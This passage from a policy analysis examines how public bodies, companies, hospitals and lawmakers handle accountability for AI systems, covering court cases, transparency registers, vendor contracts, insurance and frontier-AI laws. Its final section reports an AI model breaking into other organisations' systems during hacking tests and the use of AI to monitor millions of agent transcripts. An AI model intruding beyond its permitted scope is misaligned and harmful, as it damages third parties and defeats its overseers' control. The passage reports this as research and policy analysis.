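A public body that uses a bad system is often less exposed to damages than a company is. When it makes an unlawful decision, the usual remedy is for a court to cancel the decision and make the body decide again. English courts do not generally award damages merely because a decision was unlawful. The main consequences for the body itself are therefore likely to be redoing decisions, paying lawyers and suffering political embarrassment.

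These costs are only loosely related to the amount of harm. A court can cancel a scheme that has hurt few people, and a scheme that has hurt many can continue if nobody has the money or information to challenge it. The officials who chose the system may have changed jobs by the time a case ends, and taxpayers pay the costs.

Judges who review a public body's decision often look at how the body reached it, which could encourage public bodies to keep records more than to test their AI. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), however, the English Court of Appeal also considered whether the police had tested a vendor's facial recognition software. The police had used the software on crowds without ever trying to verify that it was free of unacceptable racial or sex bias, despite their very open-ended duty to have "due regard" to equality. The vendor had kept its training data confidential.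 The court accepted that the vendor might have commercial reasons for this, but held that the police could not rely on those reasons to avoid their own duty.

The claimant won a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully. The court had asked what the police had checked, and the vague duty then helped to bring about a real test. South Wales Police and London's Metropolitan Police later had the National Physical Laboratory test the software they were using. Its 2023 report found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups in false matches at stricter settings, but more false matches for Black people at looser ones. The police could therefore use this evidence to choose a setting.

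A legal challenge is sometimes enough to make a public body stop using an AI tool. In August 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, suspended an algorithm that sorted visa applications. A migrants' charity and the campaign group Foxglove had brought a legal challenge against it, according to the article *UK government AI tools face scrutiny over bias concerns*. Because the ministry gave way before a judgment, no court ruled on what it should have done.

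Political blame can have more severe consequences than a court order. The Dutch government resigned in January 2021 because the tax authority had wrongly pursued thousands of families for childcare benefit fraud, partly using a risk-scoring algorithm. But voters can only blame officials for systems they know about, which gives officials a reason to keep quiet about them. Several governments now require public bodies to publish details of their systems, which should make them harder to hide.

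### Canada's impact assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has applied to new federal systems since April 2020. Before a department uses a system to make or support an administrative decision, it must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire that scores the system's risk as a percentage of the maximum and places it in one of four levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. The system may decide alone at the lower two levels, but a person must make the final decision at the top two.

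A department can also reduce the score by describing its precautions. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for these, the questionnaire deducts 15% from the risk score. A system with a score of 52% then falls from the third level to the second, and the department no longer needs a person to make the final decision. That may be sensible if the precautions work, but the department answers the questions itself, so well-documented precautions can reduce the human oversight it must provide.

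The completion rate is hard to calculate because there is no agreed count of the systems the rule covers. In spring 2024 the government's website held fewer than 20 assessments, while researchers led by Joanna Redden at Western University had counted about 300 automated tools in government. A federal register published in November 2025 listed more than 400 AI systems. Many of these tools play no part in decisions about individuals, so the gap between tools and assessments does not measure how many departments broke the rule.

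Some of the assessments are missing because it was unclear which tools the rule covers. Immigration officers use a tool called Chinook to view and process many visa applications at once. The immigration department did not treat Chinook as covered because, it maintained, the tool only displays information and neither makes nor recommends decisions. Immigration lawyers objected that the display can influence what an officer reads. The argument closely resembles the one about ranked lists in hiring, and in both cases the organisation that would have to comply decided whether the rule applied.

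Published assessments list a department's precautions but seldom describe the system as it was before anyone filled in the questionnaire. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the assessment led to a change or recorded what the department had already planned.

### Britain's transparency records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard began in 2021 as a voluntary scheme, and few public bodies took part. The Public Law Project's *Ministers urged to amend data bill and make government AI transparent* reported seven official records, while the charity's own register listed 55 automated tools. Neither the Home Office nor the Department for Work and Pensions had published any records.

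The UK government made algorithmic transparency records mandatory for central departments in February 2024. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) covers a tool if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. Scoring or sorting cases counts as significant influence, even if an official decides. This test is much broader than the one in New York City's hiring rule.

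The policy also gives examples of borderline cases. Text-recognition software is out of scope if a department uses it to digitise an archive, but in scope if it reads application forms, because misreading some handwriting could affect who succeeds. Officials need not record their use of a general assistant to summarise meetings, but a tool that summarises the public's consultation responses is covered. An official who occasionally asks the assistant to summarise an applicant's file falls between these examples.

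The Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) reported that only 33 records had been published by January 2025 and criticised the slow progress. The government then promised that departments would publish records for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's website, reports that departments had published these records by the end of the year and that the total had reached 125. The Tesseract Academy's *The closest thing to a public register of government AI* found 136 records from 73 public bodies. The government's own counts have been unreliable. According to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025), a minister told Parliament in July 2025 that there were more than 70 records. Parallel Parliament also quotes another minister giving the number as "over 36" in November.

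The 100% completion rate is less impressive than it sounds, because the departments drew up the lists themselves. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) explains that each organisation had to map its own tools and decide which were in scope. Outsiders could not always check the result. A case before the ICO, the information regulator, shows that in February 2025 the Department for Work and Pensions refused to release its list of AI tools awaiting publication, saying it would publish the information later.

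The growth in records suggests that compulsion, a deadline and parliamentary attention matter. Clearer scope may also have helped, since the detailed policy appeared in December 2024, just before the fastest growth. No comparable group of departments worked to the deadline without the policy, so the policy's effect cannot be separated from the deadline's.

There is little sign that writing a record has led departments to change a tool. Departments must mark a record as "Retired" when they stop using a tool, so researchers could in time count withdrawals, but departments do not have to give a reason. The policy also lets them describe a system in general terms where details are commercially sensitive, though it warns against relying on this too broadly. A similar duty in Australia has produced documents that few people are likely to read. Government bodies there have had to publish AI transparency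 statements since February 2025, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many were hard to find and uninformative.

### American federal inventories

American federal agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a presidential order of December 2020, and Congress later put the duty into law. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the lists in 2023. Twenty of 23 agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses. Only five of the 20 had provided complete information for every entry. Doubt about what to include led to missing entries, and also led some agencies to list systems that they later decided were not AI.

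A White House memorandum of April 2025 sets requirements for "high-impact" uses of AI, those where the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. Agencies had until April 2026 to test such systems, assess their impact, monitor them, train their operators and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that does not comply, unless a senior official in the agency grants a waiver. An agency that regards an output as merely one factor among several can conclude that the system is not high-impact and avoid these duties.

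Rules under the previous administration had set a similar deadline for December 2024. Agencies got extensions of up to a year for about 200 systems. The extensions gave agencies an alternative to switching a system off, though they are reasonable when testing takes longer than expected. The inventories list some projects as retired, but an agency may drop a project because it was expensive or did not work. The inventories therefore do not show how many systems agencies stopped because of the safety requirements.

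In all three countries, the duty has produced public lists that journalists and researchers can use, which is a gain. But there is almost no evidence that the paperwork itself changed a system. The facial recognition tests in Britain followed a lawsuit, and the drone policy in an American city followed a conversation with a vendor.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when officials leave a legal doubt unresolved. From 2015 to 2019, the government used it to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The method was automated and applied to hundreds of thousands of people, although it did not use AI and the government built it rather than buying it.

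The scheme compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the welfare agency with their annual income in tax records. When the two did not match and the person did not provide payslips, the scheme spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the second half. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the scheme would treat the student as having earned A$13,000 while on benefits and demand repayment. Under Australian law, entitlement depended on what a person had actually earned in each fortnight.

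In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised officials that averaging income in this way might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing to the responsible minister in early 2015 indicated that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet a few weeks later did not explain the averaging and indicated that no new legislation was needed.

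Several later events could have settled whether averaging was lawful. In early 2017, while the Ombudsman was investigating public complaints, the department produced new internal advice that averaging was acceptable as a last resort. The Ombudsman's report did not declare the scheme unlawful. From 2017, members of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled against debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal to the tribunal's higher level, where a decision would have been public. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz advised in a draft that the method had no legal basis. The department left the advice in draft and continued the scheme.

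The government sought the Solicitor-General's opinion only in 2019, when it faced a challenge in the Federal Court. The Solicitor-General advised that averaging alone could not establish a debt. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded the case. It later repaid about A$750 million. Class actions added A$112 million in compensation, and a further settlement announced in 2025 added A$475 million.

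A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" and found that officials had misled the Ombudsman. It also recommended tighter rules on leaving legal advice in draft.

Most of the lawyers who looked directly at Robodebt's use of averaging found the same problem with it, so the scheme is a poor example of a law too vague to follow. The government's official position stayed uncertain, which was useful because a final answer would have ended a scheme that ministers expected to save a great deal of money. Coglianese and Lazer's model of company planning predicts this kind of avoidance. The eventual bill was enormous, but it came years after the decisions, and the people who made them did not have to pay it.

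A clearer benefits law would have done little to prevent this. A requirement to finish and disclose legal advice might have done more, as might an outside body able to refer the question to a court. But Robodebt is an extreme case that became famous because it failed, so we cannot tell from it how often officials leave inconvenient advice in draft.

### What ambiguity explains

Unclear rules did affect some of these public bodies' actions. English councils spent scarce time interpreting inconsistent guidance. Canada's immigration department could plausibly place Chinook outside the directive, and American agencies can argue over whether an output is the principal basis for a decision. In each country, the body that would have to do the extra work was also the first to judge whether the rules applied. A clearer definition would narrow that choice, but an outside check on the lists would help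 even under the current definitions.

Staff shortages explain much of the rest, since a city gains little from a contractual right to an accuracy figure if it cannot interpret the figure. The Public Accounts Committee reported that around half of the posts in the British civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns went unfilled in 2024. In an official survey, 70% of the government bodies had difficulty recruiting and keeping people with AI skills. The government's promised framework for buying AI has slipped from January to September 2026, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), which summarises an official letter. That letter attributed such delays partly to resources.

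Clear standards can partly make up for missing expertise. The privacy specialist who did not know what to do with an R-squared value wanted someone to set a threshold. With a suitable threshold, she could have rejected a poor system without being a statistician. But the same threshold would not suit both a chatbot and a gunshot detector, and vendors might tune their products just to meet it.

Bargaining power matters most when a vendor refuses to answer a clear question. The technology director who stopped a purchase could do so because a written policy gave her the authority and the city did not yet depend on the product. Cities whose existing office software had gained AI features could not do the same, even if their policies were precise. More than 600 public bodies now belong to the GovAI Coalition, and vendors would find it harder to refuse all of them than to refuse one city.

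Researchers could also study the coalition to separate these explanations. Its members use similar questions and contract terms, but only some have technical staff and the power to block a purchase. If those members obtained more test results from the same vendors and rejected more products, it would be hard to attribute the difference to unclear law.

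## What companies do when they buy AI

Companies buy much of the same AI software as cities, but with less outside scrutiny. They rarely publish the contracts they negotiate, so most of the evidence comes from the standard terms vendors post online. These terms affect who pays when a tool harms someone, and therefore who has a financial reason to make it safer.

The buyer and the vendor can usually each prevent some of the harm. The retail chain's vendor chose the data for the ranking tool and can retrain it, while the chain chose the settings and decides how long its recruiters spend on each application. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If the chain and the vendor were equally well informed and could bargain easily, they would have reason to put a similar rule in their contract, because cheaper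 prevention leaves more money for them to share.

### Caps, warranties and indemnities

A liability cap limits how much one party to a contract can recover from the other. A warranty is a promise about the product, for example that it performs as documented, and the buyer can claim compensation if the promise is false. An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's legal losses, such as damages and lawyers' fees. A cap can make an indemnity nearly worthless unless the contract exempts the indemnity.

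Suppose the chain pays its vendor $100,000 a year for a model it cannot inspect, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fee. Rejected applicants then win a discrimination claim that costs the chain $2 million. Even if the vendor's choice of training data caused all of the discrimination, the chain can recover only $100,000 from the vendor and must bear the other $1.9 million itself.

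The cap also gives the vendor less reason to spend on safety. Suppose the vendor has 50 such customers, each with a 20% chance of facing a claim like this during the year. Retraining the model would cost $3 million and halve that chance, preventing $10 million in expected losses. But the vendor itself would save only $500,000, so it would not retrain the model.

The customers could pay for the retraining themselves. An extra $60,000 each would cover the cost, and each would save $190,000 on average. But they would have to believe the retrained model was safer, which is hard to check from outside. A vendor could make its assurance more credible by raising the cap, since it would then lose money if the assurance were false.

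Liability caps are defensible because a vendor cannot watch how each customer uses its tool, and customers would have less reason to be careful if the vendor had to pay for their carelessness. But a cap that applies regardless of who was at fault also protects a careless vendor.

### What vendors' terms contain

The best systematic evidence comes from *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026), which examines the terms of 86 products. The products came from a list of the 50 most visited generative AI websites and a list of products that interested a technology law firm's clients. Research assistants collected the terms in the first five months of 2025, and at least two assistants read each product's terms.

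The terms for 84 of the products excluded or limited warranties, those for 73 were meant to rule out negligence claims, and those for 72 limited damages to a set amount, usually what the user had paid or a combination of that and a fixed sum. For seven products, the limit was a fixed sum alone, between $50 and $500. Indemnities mostly protected the vendor. The terms for 75 products required users to cover the vendor's losses in some circumstances, while for two products the vendor promised to cover users if the product's output infringed someone's copyright. The terms for 76 products let the vendor, but not the user, change them later.

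Newman and Sawicki left out four business products whose vendors relied heavily on private documents, so a large retailer may get better terms than the ones they studied. Reviews of business terms suggest that liability caps are still low. Bristows' *The Roadmap episode 29* (2025), a law firm's summary of ten providers' terms, found three that capped liability at 12 months' fees and one that capped it at €10,000. Reworked, a trade publication, describes 12 months' fees as typical among major enterprise providers. *Chat Ts&Cs* (Michels, Millard and abou Farhat, 2026) surveyed 20 standard contracts from 13 providers for customers in Britain and the rest of Europe, and the law firm Marks & Clerk called most of the caps it found "tiny". According to the IAPP, customers can sometimes get a higher cap by choosing a more expensive plan.

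Contracts for products other than AI also have low caps. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, Mack used data from TermScout, which certifies contracts, to compare AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general.

| Term in the contract | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
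| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to obey all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

Mack does not give the number of AI contracts, so small differences may mean little. Caps were nearly as common in ordinary software contracts, which suggests that vendors did not adopt them in response to unclear AI law. The gap is larger for promises to obey the law. AI vendors may avoid that promise because they don't know what AI law will require, or because they are newer companies that copy each other's cautious terms.

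Vendors also avoid promising that their products work well. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), an analysis of six generative AI services, found that none described the quality of its service or gave any assurance about it.

### Copyright and human review

Copyright is the main exception to this pattern. Business customers worried that an AI tool might reproduce protected work from its training data, and most major providers responded by promising to cover any resulting copyright claims. The law firm Allens (2025) found some promise of this kind in the terms of every paid tool it reviewed, but not for free versions. The proportion was lower in other samples, at five of ten providers in the Bristows summary and 33% of the AI vendors in Mack's data.

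These promises show that a contract can place a risk on the party that controls it, in this case the vendor, which chose the training data. Some also give the customer a reason to be careful. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) quotes OpenAI's terms for business customers, which withdraw the protection if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features.

Vendors are less willing to cover discrimination. An article in the National Law Review advises customers to ask for an indemnity against biased or inaccurate output but warns that the vendor may refuse. Vendors have some justification, because discrimination in hiring also depends on how an employer uses the tool. If a vendor refuses, the article suggests that the customer use this in negotiating for duties to detect bias or provide human review. A duty to test for bias would be more useful to applicants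 than an indemnity, which pays the employer after the harm has happened.

Many standard terms make the customer responsible for checking the AI's output. EM Law (2026) describes disclaimers in which customers accept sole responsibility for verifying it. One provider in the Bristows summary made customers responsible for evaluating output, including "human review as appropriate". Marks & Clerk notes that some terms in the survey by Michels and colleagues require a qualified professional to review all output.

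A clause like this can make human oversight a contractual duty even when it is oversight in name only. The retail chain would have to name a reviewer, and the vendor could blame the chain when that person missed a mistake. The vendor does not have to check that the reviewer has enough time, or supply the information needed to challenge the tool's output. Newman and Sawicki borrow Elish's idea of the crumple zone to describe a similar problem with copyright, in which users bear the consequences of a dispute between AI companies and the owners of creative work.

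Some buyers are asking for stronger contract terms. Thoughtriver's *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from a company that sells contract-review software, lists disclosure duties and audit rights among the clauses becoming standard, but describes accuracy warranties and liability for invented output as still in dispute. The right to look for problems therefore seems to be spreading faster than the right to compensation. Applicants would still benefit if buyers used their audit rights, but a signed contract does not show whether a buyer has done so.

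### What companies told researchers about the AI Act

In its 2023 study *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under drafts of the AI Act. It judged 18% to be high-risk and 42% to be low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The share of high-risk systems could therefore have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The Act's final text and the Commission's later guidelines may have settled many of the unclear cases.

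For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) asked organisations how they were coping with such doubts. They conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025, when the high-risk duties were still due to start in August 2026. They also held a workshop with 15 participants. The companies ranged from small firms to multinationals and included developers and deployers. Civil society organisations also took part.

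The German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study and gave the researchers access to its networks. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the interviews cannot show how common any response was. Companies that hoped to influence the law also had a reason to emphasise its burdens.

Most participants supported the Act's aims. Companies liked the principle of stricter rules for riskier uses but complained about applying it. An industrial engineering company was still waiting for examples of where limited risk ends and high risk begins. The head of compliance at Tiplu, a medical software company, did not know who would audit its products.

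Companies also disagreed with how the Act divides duties between developers and deployers. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, described a "chicken-and-egg problem" in which a vendor cannot tell a deployer everything the deployer needs to know without knowing how it will use the system. BMW Group pointed out that a company that substantially modifies a general-purpose model may take on duties that only the original developer can meet, such as having a strategy for complying with copyright.

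Clearer definitions would not resolve every complaint. The online bank N26 understood both the Act and German banking rules but objected to doing the same work twice. It estimated that about 90% of one assessment under the Act duplicated what the banking rules already required. Jungheinrich expected to have to maintain 20 to 50 documents.

Companies described very different responses to the uncertainty. Tiplu's head of compliance had worked with a software developer for about a year and a half to turn the Act into internal processes. Empion, a recruitment company, said it had analysed its risks, validated its systems and built testing into their design. It regarded documentation as part of good engineering anyway. The companies gave these accounts themselves and did not say whether the tests led to product changes.

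Tiplu also said that some customers responded to the same uncertainty by writing broad requirements into their tenders. Its product had to meet "all legal requirements that may apply", now and in future. A vendor can sign that clause without testing anything, and a customer can keep the signature as evidence that it took care. Tiplu's head of compliance thought that customers' purchasing staff still lacked expertise.

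Other companies postponed the work. Maria Zerhusen, Empion's head of research, complained that companies trying to comply were spending heavily while others ignored the Act because no authority was enforcing it. The engineering company considered it tempting but wrong for a firm to get "compliance more or less under control" and expect mild penalties.

Some companies avoided high-risk systems, and some customers hesitated to use AI at all. The entrepreneur Carsten Kraus gave the example of a small firm that wants a machine to stop when a camera detects a certain facial expression on someone in front of it. The firm might drop the idea because it is unsure whether EU law permits it. That would reduce the firm's legal risk but could leave its workers less safe.

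The interviews therefore include examples that fit all three views of unclear law. Enforcement and expertise seem to explain some differences between companies, since Tiplu had a specialist working on the Act while other firms were waiting for an authority to appear. But companies that sell medical or recruitment software also have more to gain from showing customers that they comply.

Companies proposed later deadlines, worked examples, templates and a single office to answer questions. They also wanted "regulatory sandboxes", in which a company tries out a system under a regulator's supervision before penalties apply. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a civil liberties group, opposed a general delay, fearing it would ease the pressure on companies and lead to the same discussions a year later. The EU later moved the deadline to December 2027, when it will be clearer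 whether that fear was justified.

Hacker and colleagues argue that simplifying the Act should make it clearer without weakening it. They recommend more rules for particular industries, less duplicate documentation and a clearer division of liability between developers and deployers. They also propose a separate EU law on AI in employment.

### Which hospitals test what they buy

Hospitals provide better evidence of what buyers do, because those in the United States report on their software in a national survey. In *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers of 2,425 hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models, for example to estimate which patients would deteriorate. Of those that did, 79% used models from the company that supplied their electronic records.

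Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on data from their own hospital or health system, and 44% had tested them for bias. Local tests matter because a model that works well on one group of patients may do badly on another. A hospital that relies on the vendor's results may not discover that a model does badly on its own patients until the model has made mistakes.

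Hospitals were more likely to run local tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed models of their own. The same federal laws apply to hospitals that test and those that do not, so unclear federal law cannot easily explain the difference. Money and expertise explain it better, although a wealthy hospital may also fear lawsuits more because it has more to lose.

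The survey is more direct evidence of testing than a contract is, but it relies on hospitals' own answers. It also would not distinguish a hospital that withdrew a biased model after testing it from one that ran a single test, filed the result and kept using the model.

### Making vendors answer to applicants

A cap limits only what the customer can recover from the vendor. Applicants have not signed the contract, so if they can sue the vendor directly, the cap does not limit their claim. An American lawsuit is testing whether they can.

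Derek Mobley sued Workday, a large supplier of personnel software, in 2023. He alleged that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, as WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports. Mobley said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

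Federal discrimination law covers employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, but let Mobley argue that it was an agent of the employers using its software. According to the complaint, those employers had delegated to the software their traditional task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin reasoned that if such a vendor could not be an agent, employers might avoid liability by delegating that task. The ruling established only that Mobley's allegations, if true, could support a claim.

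In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed for a group of applicants, and more than 15,000 people have joined it. In June 2026 Lin again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated against anyone.

Workday asked the court in November to stop applicants from suing as a group. It described itself as a software vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge" (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features in dispute, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the applicants who joined the case. The court has set a hearing for 9 March 2027 (Mills, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, 2026).

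The decision on group claims may matter as much to vendors as the question of agency. A lawsuit may be too expensive for one rejected applicant, but thousands can share the cost. In the deterrence model, group claims therefore raise the chance that harm leads to a lawsuit, and the vendor is the party that can correct the same fault for all its customers. But if customers configured the software very differently, Workday could be held responsible in a single trial for choices it did not make.

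### Colorado's division of fault

Even if applicants can sue a vendor directly, the vendor may be able to pass the cost back to the employer through an indemnity. A Colorado Act restricts this for decisions made from 1 January 2027. It allows both developers and deployers to be held liable under state discrimination law when a covered tool materially influences a decision, and requires fault to be divided between them according to each one's responsibility.

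If a court finds the retail chain's vendor 60% responsible for a $2 million loss, the vendor's share is $1.2 million and the chain's is $800,000. The Act voids a contract clause that requires the chain to reimburse the vendor's share where the liability results from the vendor's own acts or omissions. It also prevents the chain from making the vendor pay for the chain's own discrimination. Either may still buy insurance.

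The vendor is liable under these provisions only if the employer used the tool in a way that the vendor intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. If the employer used it in any other way, the ban on indemnities does not protect the employer, as long as the vendor met its duties to supply information. Those duties include describing the tool's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and explaining how to monitor it and review its decisions. The vendor must also report significant updates.

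This gives vendors a legal reason to tell buyers about weaknesses. It also gives them a reason to define the intended uses narrowly, although a vendor that advertises broader uses cannot easily rely on the narrow definition.

It is unclear whether the Act voids liability caps. It voids clauses that have "the effect of" holding a party harmless for its own discrimination, but otherwise leaves commercial terms in force. If the chain had paid the whole $2 million and tried to recover the vendor's $1.2 million share, a $100,000 cap could have that effect. A court may have to decide whether the cap is void, so companies can still end up disputing their contracts under a law that clarifies liability.

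Lawmakers have also made it harder for employers to blame the software. The Colorado Act states that using automated technology is no defence to liability under state or federal law. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, Mills reports.

### Disclaimers in court

Courts elsewhere have held companies responsible for what their AI systems tell the public. In June 2026 a court in Munich ruled that Google was liable for its AI search summaries. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. It regarded the summaries as "above all an expression of Google's business activities".

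Google's defence resembled the disclaimers that make customers responsible for checking output. But the ruling concerned information Google showed the public, so it does not decide whether a disclaimer binds a company that accepted it in a contract. Schneier cites tests in which about 10% of the summaries contained mistakes, and argues that liability could push Google to reduce errors. Google could also show fewer summaries, or fight individual claims and change little.

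A Canadian case from 2024 shows how liability can fall on a deployer. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discount that the airline then refused him. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay. If another company supplied the chatbot, Air Canada's ability to recover the money from it would depend on their contract.

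### What insurers exclude and what they ask for

An insurer that examines a company's AI use before setting the price can reward real precautions, provided it can distinguish them from paperwork.

Some insurers have instead excluded AI from their policies. *AI in Client-Facing Contracts*, a guide for companies that sell services, describes an exclusion from Hamilton Insurance Group for professional liability claims "in any way involving" generative AI, and a broader one from WR Berkley that applies to AI-related claims against directors and professionals. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, offered optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the policyholder, so a company that notices one has a stronger reason to test its AI tools or stop using them.

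According to the same guide, several insurers now require companies renewing a policy to confirm that they govern their use of AI, including by showing that their client contracts address it. A company could meet that contract requirement by adding a clause. The guide relies on law firms' accounts of the market and does not show how many policies contain such conditions.

A narrower type of insurance covers losses caused by underperforming AI. Armilla, a company backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched this kind of cover in 2025. It assesses a model first, and the policy can pay if the model's performance later falls well below its original level, so someone has to measure performance. But a model that was biased from the start might remain just as biased without triggering a payment.

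### Whether testing has changed

Changes in contract wording are easier to document than changes in testing. A new promise, tender clause or insurance exclusion does not show that a company ran a new test or corrected a tool. No one has yet published measurements of vendors' error rates before and after the lawsuits and statutes.

Hospitals provide the best sign of a change in testing. The US health department's technology office reported in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI* (2025) that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals using it in 2024, 82% said they had evaluated models for accuracy and 74% for bias. Those shares are far above the 61% and 44% that Nong and colleagues reported for 2023, but the two reports may differ in how they counted hospitals that tested only some of their models.

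Federal regulators had also published rules in 2024. From January 2025, one required vendors of certified records software to give hospitals information about the data and testing behind their predictive tools. From May 2025, another required hospitals that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination by such tools. Hospitals may have started testing to prepare for these rules, but they were also gaining experience with AI, and the survey did not cover their reasons.

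## What this implies for rules on the most capable AI systems

A hospital can compare a predictive model's warnings with what later happened to its patients. The companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, known as *frontier* AI, have no comparable record of outcomes for the harms that most worry lawmakers, such as a model helping someone to build a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have still written rules for these companies, and Congress is considering more. Some of the evidence from hiring, medicine and procurement can help the people drafting these rules, but not all of it applies.

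### How frontier AI differs from a hiring tool

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) puts the number of frontier developers at roughly five. A national agency could assign a permanent team to each of them, whereas New York City's regulator has thousands of employers to watch.

These developers also deploy their own models. A company's staff may use a new model to write code, run experiments and help train the next model before any customer sees it. No purchase contract governs this use, and no buyer asks for test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats internal use as the greater source of danger from *misalignment*, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied the same danger in a pilot exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February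 to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the AI agents that these companies use internally.

Agents, which carry out long series of actions on their own, can also do more work than people can check. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests of its hacking skills. The company had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the later search for similar cases. An automated scan of about 481 million transcripts, the records of what models had done, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 years of full-time work, so Anthropic had little choice but to use an AI model for the review.

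The harms also differ in frequency. A tool that ranks 600 applicants for every vacancy soon produces enough decisions to show a pattern. California's frontier law addresses single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a company had a one in 1,000 chance of causing such an incident each year, it would have a 99% chance of avoiding one for ten years. Halving the risk would raise that chance to 99.5%, so nobody could tell from a company's record whether it had been careful.

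### Which earlier findings carry over

Some findings should apply to the most capable systems with little change. New York's employers and Canada's immigration department were the first to judge whether a rule covered their own systems, and a frontier developer similarly judges whether its model has become dangerous enough to need stricter precautions. The developer may also prefer not to run a test whose result would oblige it to delay a valuable product. Automation bias may get worse, since reviewers see fewer mistakes as a model improves and find the remaining ones harder to recognise.

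Edelman's theory, in which employers copied one another's structures until judges accepted them, applies less well to frontier developers. They may copy one another too. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on rules requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will assess and reduce severe risks. But a regulator can read five frameworks closely and ask each company what it did, which no agency could do for every American employer.

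The research on doctors is a poor guide to how liability would affect frontier developers. Malpractice happens often enough for lawyers to bring cases, insurers to set prices and economists to compare states. Developers may never face a lawsuit over a catastrophe, or may face one for more than they can pay.

Frontier developers also employ many of the people who best understand these models, whereas a retailer usually has no one who can test its ranking tool. Here it is public agencies that are short of specialists, so, like the American meat inspectors, they could end up unable to judge whether a company's safety plan is any good.

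### What current laws demand

In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety assessments and audits on developers of very large models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that later state bills shifted from liability towards transparency.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework and release a report with each new frontier model. They must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and they may not retaliate against employees who report serious dangers.

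New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires a published framework but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

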